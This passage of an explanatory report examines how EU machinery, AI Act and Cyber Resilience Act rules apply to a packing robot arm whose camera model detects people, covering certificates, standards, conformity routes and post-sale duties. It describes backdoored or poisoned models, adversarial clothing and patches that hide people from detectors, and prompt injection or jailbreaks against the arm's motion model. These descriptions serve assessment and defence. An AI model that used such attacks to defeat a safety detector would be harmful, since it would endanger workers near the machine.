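For a set that small, the manufacturer should have someone watch every recording. At a minute each, 202 recordings take less than three and a half hours. But this doesn't help with a ready-made base model, because the manufacturer may never see the data it was trained on.

Testers can also search the finished model for a trigger. One method calculates the smallest visible pattern that changes the model's output across many images. An unusually small pattern suggests that somebody planted it. This method could find a sticker or a logo, but not a trigger based on the starting position of the arm's joints, so a clean result is evidence against only the kinds of trigger the search covered.

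ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, is similarly cautious in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it. This record lets a manufacturer check whether its model was trained on a dataset later reported as poisoned, though the record itself won't reveal an attack.

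### Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. It suits the arm's runtime monitor well. The rule "send the stop command if the arm exceeds 0.25 metres per second" involves a few numbers and a short program, so an engineer can cover every case.

For a neural network, one common method calculates the range of values that each unit can take and passes those ranges to the next layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. However, the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones. If a later calculation subtracts a from itself, the true answer is always 0, but using only the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can make a proof fail even when the network behaves correctly. More exact methods take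 much longer.

Stating what the proof should cover is also hard, because nobody can define mathematically which possible images show a person at a bench. Researchers therefore usually start from one image and prove a property of all the images close to it.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given image, no change below a stated size alters the model's answer. The proof holds however the attacker chooses the change. But the answer may be wrong. If the model misses a person in the original image, it will also miss them after any change below that size.

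#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is widely used to obtain certificates for large networks. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters this collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

The size of the certified change is:

certified change = noise level × z

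Here z is the point below which the stated share of a standard bell curve lies, which is 2.33 for 99% agreement. With a noise level of 0.25 and colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The size of a change is measured by its Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, three per pixel. If the attacker can change each value by up to 1, the norm of the change can reach √7,500, or about 87, which is roughly 150 times what the certificate covers. Changing just one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1, which is already more than the certificate covers.

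Adding more noise doesn't solve this, because certifying a change of 87 with the same agreement would require a noise level of about 37 on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 1, and nothing would remain of the picture. The certificate is better suited to faint changes across the whole image, such as an intruder might make in the camera's data stream, but even there it covers only very small changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a norm of 0.58 spread evenly amounts to less than half a brightness step on the usual 256-step scale.

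Smoothing is also slow. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of noisy copies agree, the system needs 299 copies that all give the same answer. At thirty images a second, the model would have to run almost 9,000 times a second.

#### Certificates designed for patches

Other certificates hold for any change confined to a patch of limited size. Most work by masking, in which the system runs the model repeatedly with a blank square covering a different part of the image each time. It positions the squares so that, wherever a patch of up to the assumed size lies, at least one square hides it completely. For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, squares 79 pixels wide in 36 positions are enough.

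Suppose the model finds a person in all 36 masked copies of a clean image. An attacker then adds a patch that makes the full image look like an empty bench. One of the squares hides the patch, so that copy is identical to the clean copy with the same mask, and the model still finds the person. If the arm stops whenever the model finds a person in any copy, the patch can't prevent the stop. But the model has to run 36 times per image, and each run is another chance of a false stop.

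Three recent papers extend the method. *CertMask* (2025) uses geometry to construct a set of masks that provably covers every possible patch position, with computation that grows only linearly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) handles images that earlier certified detection methods couldn't, because the model misclassified them or gave different answers for different masks. That matters at the packing bench, where a mask may cover the only visible part of someone half hidden behind a box. *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already contain a patch when the system receives them. This matters in operation because, unlike in laboratory certification, there is no guarantee that the images a working arm receives are clean.

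The method still has severe limits for the packing arm. The designer has to assume a maximum patch size, and *CertMask* leaves unknown sizes and video to future work. Clothing is a worse problem because the pattern may cover most of the wearer's body, and a mask large enough to hide the pattern also hides the person. The method also compares labels such as "person" and "empty", so it doesn't transfer directly to a motion model, which outputs movements.

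### Assurance cases

An assurance case connects such evidence to a safety claim in a structured argument. The author states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. An assessor can then challenge a particular step instead of judging a collection of test reports.

For an arm that relies on its camera alone to protect someone leaning over the bench, the main claim might be that the arm stops before it touches that person, even if somebody is trying to prevent this. A sketch of the case could look like this:

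| Smaller claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The arm runs the model that the manufacturer tested | Signatures, secure start-up and failed attempts to install altered weights | Strong |
| The model detects people in ordinary use | Test images and physical trials with plain clothing | Fairly strong within the tested conditions |
| Nobody planted a backdoor in the model | Records of data sources, inspection and a search for triggers | Weak if the base model came from outside |
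| The model detects people whom someone is trying to hide | Adaptive attacks, trials with adversarial jackets and certificates | Weakest |
| The arm stops in time once the model detects someone | Measured reaction and stopping times | Strong |

The claim that nobody can hide a person from the system is the weakest because its evidence is mainly failed attacks. Concluding that no attack can succeed requires assuming the testers were skilled enough to find one that would, and the history of broken defences makes that doubtful. Certificates would remove the need for this assumption if they covered printed clothing, but they don't.

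Doubts about individual claims also accumulate. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the five claims can be only about 77% confident that all five hold, if the doubts are independent.

The best fix is usually to limit the arm's speed and force so that contact can't injure anyone. The safety case then depends on measurements of speed and force, which are much easier to defend.

Critics of assurance cases point out that the author usually wants to sell the product and may look only for evidence in its favour. For example, after a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. For the packing arm, the manufacturer could reduce this risk by having someone other than the author write down how each claim might be false, and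 by keeping unanswered objections in the case.

### Standards on AI security and robustness

None of the published standards described here sets a numerical pass mark, although a manufacturer would like a standard to state how many attacks a detector has to withstand.

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025 | Security of AI systems from design to disposal |
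| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Published | Assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| prEN 18282 | Draft of May 2026 | Cybersecurity of AI systems, for the AI Act |
| prEN 18229-5 | Project began in August 2026 | Robustness of AI systems, for the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development in July 2026 | Testing of AI |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the status of the two ISO/IEC series. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes TR 103 910, which provides methods and metrics for testing the correctness, robustness and security of systems based on machine learning.

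#### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Read literally, this would rule out every detector that Zhang and colleagues tested against adversarial clothing. But ETSI also accepts that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls, and it doesn't specify how much a system must withstand.

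The testing rules mostly cover process. Developers must test every system they release as part of a security assessment, and must re-evaluate any released model they plan to use, which would include a ready-made base model. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills, and new security tests after a major update. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell the operator, who must tell the users. A manufacturer following the standard would therefore have to disclose that its camera model fails to detect a certain jacket if it couldn't fix the problem.

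A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity with these provisions. ETSI was still developing it in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment of systems that change through updates or retraining.

#### The drafts for the AI Act

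The draft standard prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks. The version issued by the Slovenian standards institute groups measures for each type of attack under the headings prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Its chapter on testing has clauses on poisoning, adversarial attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and red-team tests.

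Its definitions are wider than those in the draft machinery standard, EN 50742, but not all of them fit a robot. Its definition of an adversarial example is an input with a "small perturbation", which describes faint noise better than a patterned jacket. However, its separate definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, which clearly includes the jacket. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection as instructions that an attacker gives to the system or hides in material it processes. A label on a box that misleads the motion model would be indirect prompt injection.

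The testing chapter ends with a clause titled "Acceptance criteria", where a pass mark would naturally go, but the draft's outline gives no number. The clause shares a page with four other headings, which leaves room for a rule on how to choose criteria but hardly for thresholds for different kinds of machine. The introduction also makes fixed thresholds seem unlikely, because the drafters aim for an "appropriate" level of resilience, offer no guarantee against all attacks, and let a provider use alternative measures if it can justify them.

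The public comment period closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards covered by the decision can skip the formal vote if the comment stage goes well, and the drafters then address the comments in the next edition. If this applies to prEN 18282, manufacturers could get the standard sooner, but a request for clearer acceptance criteria might have to wait for the next edition.

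The standard on robustness is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists part 2 of the EN 18229 series as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes a document on transparency. According to DIN, work on a separate part for robustness began only on 4 August 2026. That leaves two years until the AI requirements for machinery must apply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies have already missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the AI Act standards.

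#### Would a pass mark help?

A fixed number would give authorities something to enforce and let a small manufacturer know when it had tested enough. But a fixed list of test patterns would show manufacturers what to train for and attackers what to avoid, and it would soon be out of date. A standard could instead fix the test conditions. For example, it could require independent testers with full access to the model to spend 20 days designing attacks, then run the best one 300 times on the complete machine. The machine would fail if it ever touched the dummy. These figures are illustrative. Under such a standard, the attacks would improve as the testers did, and the manufacturer would still know in advance what counted as a pass.

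## Choosing a route to prove conformity

Even with good test results, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment before selling the packing arm. The assessment procedure determines whether anyone outside the company sees those results. The available procedures depend mainly on where the camera system falls in Annex I to the Machinery Regulation.

### Four procedures and who may use them

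Article 25 contains four procedures, which EU law labels with letters:

- Module A, internal production control: the manufacturer writes the technical documentation, controls production and declares conformity without outside help.
- Modules B and C, EU type-examination: a notified body examines the design and a representative machine, and the manufacturer then ensures that every later machine matches it.
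- Module H, full quality assurance: a notified body approves and audits the company's system for designing, making and testing its machines.
- Module G, unit verification: a notified body examines and tests a single finished machine, which suits a one-off production cell.

| Product | Module A | Modules B and C, H or G |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour, sold separately | No | Yes, the manufacturer chooses one |
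| Arm with a built-in self-evolving system that ensures a safety function | Only for the rest of the arm | Yes, for that system |
| Other device that detects people, sold separately | Only with harmonised standards or common specifications for that category that cover all the relevant requirements | Yes |
| Machine outside Annex I | Yes, and no other procedure | No |

The third row matters for a camera model whose training ended before sale. Part B of Annex I includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they learn. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" is right, a supplier that sells such a camera system separately would need a notified body unless suitable standards cover every relevant requirement, including those on attacks. A manufacturer that builds the same system into its own arm would not need one, although the people at the bench face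 the same risk.

Buying a certified camera system can also save work. According to recital 54, a machine doesn't need its own outside assessment merely because it contains a safety component that has already had one. The arm's manufacturer still has to show that the arm stops in time when the camera system sends a stop signal.

A cautious manufacturer that chooses type-examination may later learn that its arm was outside Annex I. Strictly, it will have used the wrong procedure, because module A is the only one for machines outside that annex. This matters little in practice, since the manufacturer will still have prepared the documentation, controlled production and signed a declaration, as module A requires.

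The one exception to outside assessment is for emergencies. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a member state may allow crisis-relevant machines onto the market before a notified body has assessed them, but only after the Commission activates the emergency rules. These machines carry no CE marking.

### What a notified body examines

For type-examination, the manufacturer applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't applied to another. The body studies the technical documentation and examines a specimen. If the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard, the body checks that it did so correctly. Otherwise, the body must judge whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirement, using whatever tests it considers appropriate.

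An adversarial jacket would currently fall into the second category. One notified body might dress a dummy in three published patterns, while another might hire specialists to design new ones. The European Union doesn't prescribe either test. A body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons and inform the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to try one body after another. But the manufacturer can still start with the one it expects to be least demanding.

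A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, and changes that may affect conformity need additional approval. If the manufacturer retrains the camera model every three months, it could need about 20 approvals over the life of one certificate.

Full quality assurance avoids most of these approvals, because the manufacturer reports changes to its quality system rather than to each machine model. But the notified body also examines less. Its auditors visit the company and review the documentation for one machine model in each category, to judge whether the company can identify the requirements and do the necessary tests. They may also visit unannounced and test products, but they don't have to. Since retraining can introduce new weaknesses, type-examination gives better evidence about a particular version of the camera model.

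With either procedure, the notified body's number follows the CE marking. If an arm has a self-evolving camera system, a buyer could easily think the number means that the body assessed the whole arm. The body assesses only the camera system, and the motion model doesn't have to be examined by anyone outside the company.

Existing type-examination certificates for listed products under the 2006 Directive stay valid until they expire, according to the European Commission's minutes of April 2026, but the products must also meet the new requirements. A manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only cyber-safety, AI safety or both. Certificates under the new Regulation last five years from the date of issue, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, but manufacturers can't use them before 20 January 2027. A certificate issued on 20 July 2026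 therefore gives four and a half years of use.

### Three sources of a presumption of conformity

A presumption of conformity makes a product harder to challenge, because an authority has to explain why the standard or certificate wasn't enough. The Machinery Regulation provides three main sources of this presumption, each with different limits.

#### Harmonised machinery standards

The Commission is reviewing about 670 standards cited under the 2006 Directive so that it can cite them again under the new Regulation. It plans to add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover a new requirement. An existing robot standard could therefore give a presumption of conformity for crushing hazards but not for software attacks.

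Such a gap doesn't change the procedure for an arm outside Annex I, but it can rule out module A for a laser scanner or a press in Part B. The Commission confirmed that these products may need a notified body if no appropriate standard covers their digital elements. EN 50742, the planned standard on corruption, could fill part of the gap, but it addresses nearly all machinery, whereas Article 25 requires standards "specific to that category". The minutes refer to "updated or supplementary" standards, so the Commission apparently expects manufacturers to combine standards.

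Even ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, may be a problem for a robot arm without a fence. France told the Commission's expert group that the draft revision accepts alternatives where physical guards are impractical, which appears to conflict with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. The group agreed that the draft needed improvement.

A member state can also object to a standard it considers inadequate. France objected to a standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing accidents in which the mowers overturned. A state objecting that a standard ignores adversarial clothing could cite laboratory results but no accidents.

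#### Cybersecurity certificates

Article 20(9) covers machines with a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme adopted through the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Once the Official Journal lists the scheme, these machines are presumed to conform with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of Annex III, "insofar as" the certificate or statement covers those sections' requirements. This looks like the most direct route to a presumption of conformity on attacks, because those are the two sections that address them.

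A cybersecurity certificate has to cover the machine or a related product such as a safety component, so a certified chip inside the controller isn't enough. The first EU scheme, EUCC, covers information-technology products such as chips and smart cards. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method in which the applicant states security claims and a laboratory evaluates them. If the claims concern only passwords and updates, the certificate provides no evidence about whether a patterned jacket could fool the learned control system.

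Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act don't fill this gap, because Article 20 gives them no effect of their own under machinery law. A manufacturer can still reuse the test results as evidence. The first of these standards appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

#### Standards made for the AI Act

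*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the third source, Article 20(10). This is the temporary presumption for high-risk AI systems that follow standards or common specifications made for the AI Act, and it covers the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems".

The Commission hasn't yet added its AI requirements to Annex III, but a manufacturer could argue that the presumption of conformity can already apply to rules in that annex. Section 1.2.1 covers self-evolving control systems, some of which would be high-risk, and Article 20(10) took effect in July 2026 on a date that didn't depend on the delegated acts.

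The opposite reading is stronger. The phrase closely matches the Commission's instruction to add requirements "in respect of" high-risk AI systems, and recital 42 presents the temporary presumption as helping to avoid a legal gap when those requirements start to apply. Also, the AI Act's rule for classifying AI in products as high-risk applies only from 2 August 2028, so it is doubtful that any camera model formally counts as high-risk before then. A manufacturer selling an arm in 2027 shouldn't rely on Article 20(10) to show that the arm withstands attacks.

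Once the new requirements apply, the presumption of conformity in Article 20(10) could be too broad. Machinery standards and cybersecurity certificates create a presumption only for the requirements they cover, but Article 20(10) contains no such limit. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that followed only EN 18286, the quality management standard, might claim a presumption for robustness as well. A court would probably reject this claim, because Article 20(10) refers to "relevant" standards and recital 42 refers to standards that cover the relevant essential requirements.

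A robustness standard for AI in general would still not set the pass mark for the packing arm. Bisconti (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, proposes that general standards set out processes and types of evidence, while profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. A profile could then specify how close the arm may come to a dummy in adversarial clothing. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* doubts this approach because it considers it hardly feasible for standards to be both generic and sensitive to context. IBF Solutions reports that a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery is planned.

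On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal advantage.

### When no standard covers an attack

Without a standard, the manufacturer has to make the argument itself. For the jacket, it could proceed as follows:

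1. Name the requirement, which is mainly section 1.2.1(a) on malicious attempts.
2. State which attacks it considers reasonably foreseeable and why.
3. Choose a published method or write its own test protocol, and describe it in the technical file.
4. Test the complete arm and record the failures as well as the successes.
5. Explain what protects people when the detector fails, and tell users about any remaining risk.

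The fifth step may make the others much easier. If an independent laser scanner stops the arm, the manufacturer can rely largely on established standards for scanners and stopping distances. If the camera is the only protection, proof of conformity depends on the manufacturer's own tests.

#### Common specifications

The Commission can also adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, where a suitable standard is missing. It must first have asked the standards organisations for a standard. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list the machinery standards it asked CEN and CENELEC to write or revise. Even if the organisations fail to deliver a suitable standard, the Commission may adopt common specifications only if no reference to one has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear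 within a reasonable period. Recital 47 limits that period to one year after the deadline.

Before using this power, the Commission should also consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. That could weaken the case for a common specification on adversarial inputs, which have no standard largely because it is hard to set a test for them.

A pending amendment would widen the Commission's power to issue common specifications. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the text, which negotiators agreed on 9 June 2026 and the member states' representatives confirmed on 26 June. Its recitals would allow common specifications where harmonised standards don't exist or "are insufficient". The second ground could matter for the packing arm if the Commission cites EN 50742 as covering malicious attempts, even though the standard has no test for misleading sensor inputs.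 Under the present rules, that citation could prevent the Commission from issuing a common specification on the same requirement, but the amendment would allow the Commission to argue that the standard was insufficient.

The agreed text also includes a last resort for when international standards organisations don't cooperate and the European ones therefore can't adopt their standards. The Commission could then act without first requesting a European standard, but would have to publish information about any outside contractors who helped with the drafting. This could affect many machines, since CEN-CENELEC reported that 49% of roughly 800 harmonised machinery standards are joint European and international standards.

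The last resort would be temporary because the EU is revising its general standardisation rules. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission's October 2026 proposals would speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation. Common specifications would remain voluntary, and whoever wrote one for adversarial clothing would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

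### The technical file for the packing arm

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The right-hand column suggests how a manufacturer could apply the main items to the arm.

| Required content | For the packing arm |
|---|---|
| Description and intended use | The task, the movement space and the objects the arm may handle, in terms an inspector can check |
| Risk assessment, protective measures and remaining risks | All four routes of attack, the clauses that apply, and reasons for excluding any attack as unforeseeable |
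| Standards applied, in full or in part | The parts of EN 50742 used, and the attacks they don't cover |
| Other technical specifications | Methods for checking training data and running attack trials |
| Test results | Stopping distances, trials with plain and adversarial clothing, and all failures |
| Characteristics, capabilities and limitations of sensor-based safety systems, with their data, development and validation | Sources of the recordings and base model, lighting limits, and patterns known to defeat the detector |
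| Measures to keep series production in conformity | How the manufacturer ensures that each arm receives the tested model and settings |
| Source code or programming logic of safety software, if an authority needs it | The code, with the weights and instructions needed to run the model |

The item on sensor-based safety systems is the most useful for a learned component. It applies where sensor data controls safety-related operations, whether or not the system is self-evolving, so a manufacturer that takes the narrow reading still has to describe the camera model's data and limitations "where appropriate". The manufacturer should also record why it chose that reading.

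A trained system may not behave identically in every test run. Bisconti suggests treating a technical check as reproducible if the measured property remains stable across runs. For the arm, that means recording how often it stopped over many trials rather than reporting one successful stop.

A technical file that discloses the system's weaknesses is also useful to an attacker, since it may describe a pattern that defeats the detector. Notified-body staff have a duty of professional secrecy, but the manufacturer should still store such details separately and restrict access to them.

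### What each route would establish about an attack

The table assumes that the notified body tests for attacks, although current rules don't guarantee this in any detail. Each entry gives what the result would establish, then what it would leave unresolved.

| Route | Connection | Supply of data or models | Sensors | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own assessment | The manufacturer accepts responsibility; no independent check | Same | Same | Same |
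| Type-examination | The specimen resisted the attacks tried; the update server may be weak | The file accounts for the data; a backdoor may remain | The specimen stopped for the patterns tested; others may work | The protective function held for the instructions tried; the motion model may accept dangerous tasks |
| Full quality assurance | The company has a process for secure updates; one version may be weak | The company checks its suppliers; one dataset may be poisoned | The company can run attack trials; the body may not have repeated them | The company considers misuse; a jailbreak may still work |
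| Unit verification | This arm resisted the attacks tried; later updates may be weak | The file accounts for this arm's data; a backdoor may remain | This arm stopped for the patterns tested; others may work | This arm's protective function held for the instructions tried; other instructions may cause harm |
| EU cybersecurity certificate | The product meets the certified claims; other connections may be weak | The software is genuine, if the claims cover this; it may contain a backdoor | Nothing, unless the claims cover misleading inputs | Nothing, unless the claims cover harmful instructions |

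A cybersecurity certificate and a type-examination can complement each other. The certificate suits the controller and its update process, while the type-examination can include physically checking that the arm stops. Neither gives much assurance against a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Capacity, expertise and cost

There is little evidence on the capacity of notified bodies. European Accreditation's *Joint workshop with the European Commission on the Machinery Regulation*, an announcement of a May 2026 event, says that the EU's database already listed "several" notified bodies for the Regulation. It identifies AI-powered safety functions and cyber-safety as new elements in assessing their competence. States designate each body for particular categories of machine, so fewer of them may be entitled to assess learned components. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised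 by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025) reports one early designation. TÜV Rheinland sells such assessments, so the designation shows its commercial interest, but the article doesn't indicate how many camera models it could examine in a year.

The notified bodies' February 2026 list of specialist groups includes groups for woodworking machines, presses, vehicle lifts and safety components, but none for machine learning. A temporary working group drafted the bodies' guidance on self-evolving systems. According to that guidance, a machinery body that assesses such systems must meet some of the AI Act's rules on independence and competence, but doesn't need full designation under the Act.

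Those rules on competence no longer apply directly to machinery. The Machinery Regulation requires staff with technical knowledge and "sufficient and appropriate experience", but this requirement does not mention AI. A notified body without its own specialists can subcontract attack trials if the client agrees. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work.

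The most prominent cost figure comes from DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that had campaigned to move machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. *AI omnibus* (2026) says the move saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. The estimate draws on a study published by the German AI Association, another industry group, and the General Catalyst Institute, which a venture-capital firm founded. The figure is an upper limit and covers compliance work in general rather than a notified body's fee. Some of the saving may disappear when the delegated acts introduce corresponding requirements into machinery law.

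The machine builders' per-platform estimate, which they cited when asking for a delay, is for the cost of meeting the new requirements. A small manufacturer can't work out from either figure what it would pay to have one camera system examined. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and notified bodies must take their interests into account when setting fees. That duty may lower the fees, but a thorough attack trial still takes the same number of specialists and days.

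## Duties after sale: updates, reporting, logs and liability

Conformity assessment covers the packing arm as sold. The arm may then work for ten or fifteen years, while the manufacturer retrains its models and researchers publish new attacks. The Machinery Regulation contains few duties for that period. For a connected machine, most post-sale duties come from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's new product-liability rules help determine who pays if somebody is injured.

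### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Act covers hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a data connection to another device or a network. It therefore covers the remotely serviced arm, and probably the arm in an isolated cell, because a technician updates that arm by plugging in another device.

Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks and design the product to address them. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market. After sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly and distribute updates securely. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the product's software components. If that list includes the ready-made base model behind a learned component, the manufacturer can quickly find every affected arm when someone reports a backdoor in that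 model. Training recordings are less clearly software components.

These duties last for a support period that the manufacturer sets. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026, the period must reflect the product's expected life and be at least five years unless that life is shorter. If factories normally keep packing arms for twelve years, five years of support is too short. Under the guidance, repeating the same tests at intervals without reviewing them is not enough. A manufacturer that tested the camera model against three printed jackets in 2027 should therefore consider adding patterns that researchers publish in 2029.

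Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance doesn't count the servers a manufacturer uses to distribute security updates as part of the product. The draft of EN 50742 also excludes these servers, although an attacker who controls one can reach every robot arm it updates. The manufacturer must still distribute updates securely, but an assessor who examines only the product may never check the servers.

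The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) explains that manufacturers can use a type-examination certificate under the Machinery Regulation as evidence under the Act until 11 June 2028 at the latest. The certificate can serve as evidence for the risks in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer must still deal with any cybersecurity risks it doesn't cover.

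### What the manufacturer must report, and when

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. According to another law firm's summary, Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they also cover products sold before the Act's main duties start in December 2027. The manufacturer reports through one platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident-response team.

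| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform doesn't record that moment, so a manufacturer needs its own record to show that it met the deadlines. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

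The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If publishing technical details could help attackers, the European Commission's draft lets the manufacturer share them only with the customers concerned. For the packing arm, the manufacturer could tell factories to slow the arm down without circulating the pattern that defeats its camera.

A report under the Act doesn't replace the one that machinery law requires when a non-conforming arm endangers people. The manufacturer must send that report immediately to the authorities in every member state where it sold the arm. Machinery law doesn't define "immediately" in hours, but the 24-hour limit for cybersecurity reports doesn't justify waiting a day.

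### Is a weakness to printed patterns a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A camera model that overlooks anyone in a certain jacket has a weakness. The jacket could arguably count as a cyber threat even if nobody breaks into a network, because EU law defines that term as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people.

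Other texts support the wide reading. A recital of the Act names data poisoning and adversarial attacks as AI-specific vulnerabilities that the risk assessment of a high-risk AI system should consider. CEN's *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, also calls them AI-specific vulnerabilities. The packing arm's camera model has the same weakness even if the arm is never legally classed as high-risk.

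Under the wide reading, this weakness is a known exploitable vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues found it in every detector they tested, so manufacturers could have to stop selling machines with learned person detectors in December 2027, which seems absurd.

The word "exploitable" avoids most of this problem. It covers only vulnerabilities that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions, and the European Commission's draft excludes those that work only in a laboratory or simulation. A pattern that has fooled a detector only in digital tests may therefore not count. A printed jacket that fools the detector while the wearer is moving is much more likely to count. But if an independent scanner stops the arm, an attacker can't use the jacket effectively. The same camera model can therefore contain an exploitable vulnerability only when the arm lacks such a scanner.

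According to the draft, a manufacturer can learn of a vulnerability from a public database, a researcher, prominent media reports or its own testing. A company that runs thorough attack trials may therefore discover a reason not to sell its arm that a careless competitor would miss. Deliberately avoiding the trials for this reason would breach other duties, because the Act also requires a risk assessment and regular tests.

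Retraining can't fully fix the weakness, but the manufacturer can lower the arm's speed, add a scanner or stop offering the mode that relies on the camera alone. Orrick notes that if available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the design, functions or intended purpose.

The reporting duty is much narrower than the duty to fix. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so neither a research paper nor the manufacturer's own trial triggers a report. After a real attack, the best evidence would be the jacket. If investigators took it for ordinary clothing, the manufacturer would probably record a detection failure and report nothing to ENISA.

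The European Commission may still clarify this. The minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026) describe planned guidance on how the Act and the AI Act fit together, covering security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. In June the Commission aimed to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery, so the guidance may answer the question more clearly for other products than for robot arms.

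### When an update requires a new conformity assessment

Both laws require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but they define it differently. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine already sold must meet three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
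3. It makes new guards or protective devices necessary, and these involve changing the safety control system, or it requires extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change, whether the manufacturer, an integrator or the factory, has to carry out the new assessment. They don't have to repeat tests on unaffected machines in the same assembly.

Retraining will rarely meet all three conditions. If the manufacturer planned to retrain the camera model every three months, the first condition is not met. A company could try to exploit this by writing "we may update the models" in its technical file, but the risk assessment has to address the updates the manufacturer foresees. A plan that doesn't consider what retraining could make worse is therefore weak support for a claim that the retraining was planned.

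Even an unplanned update that makes the detector worse may fall outside the definition, because the fix could be a better model rather than a new guard. The update may still leave the arm in breach of the essential requirements, and the manufacturer then has to correct it.

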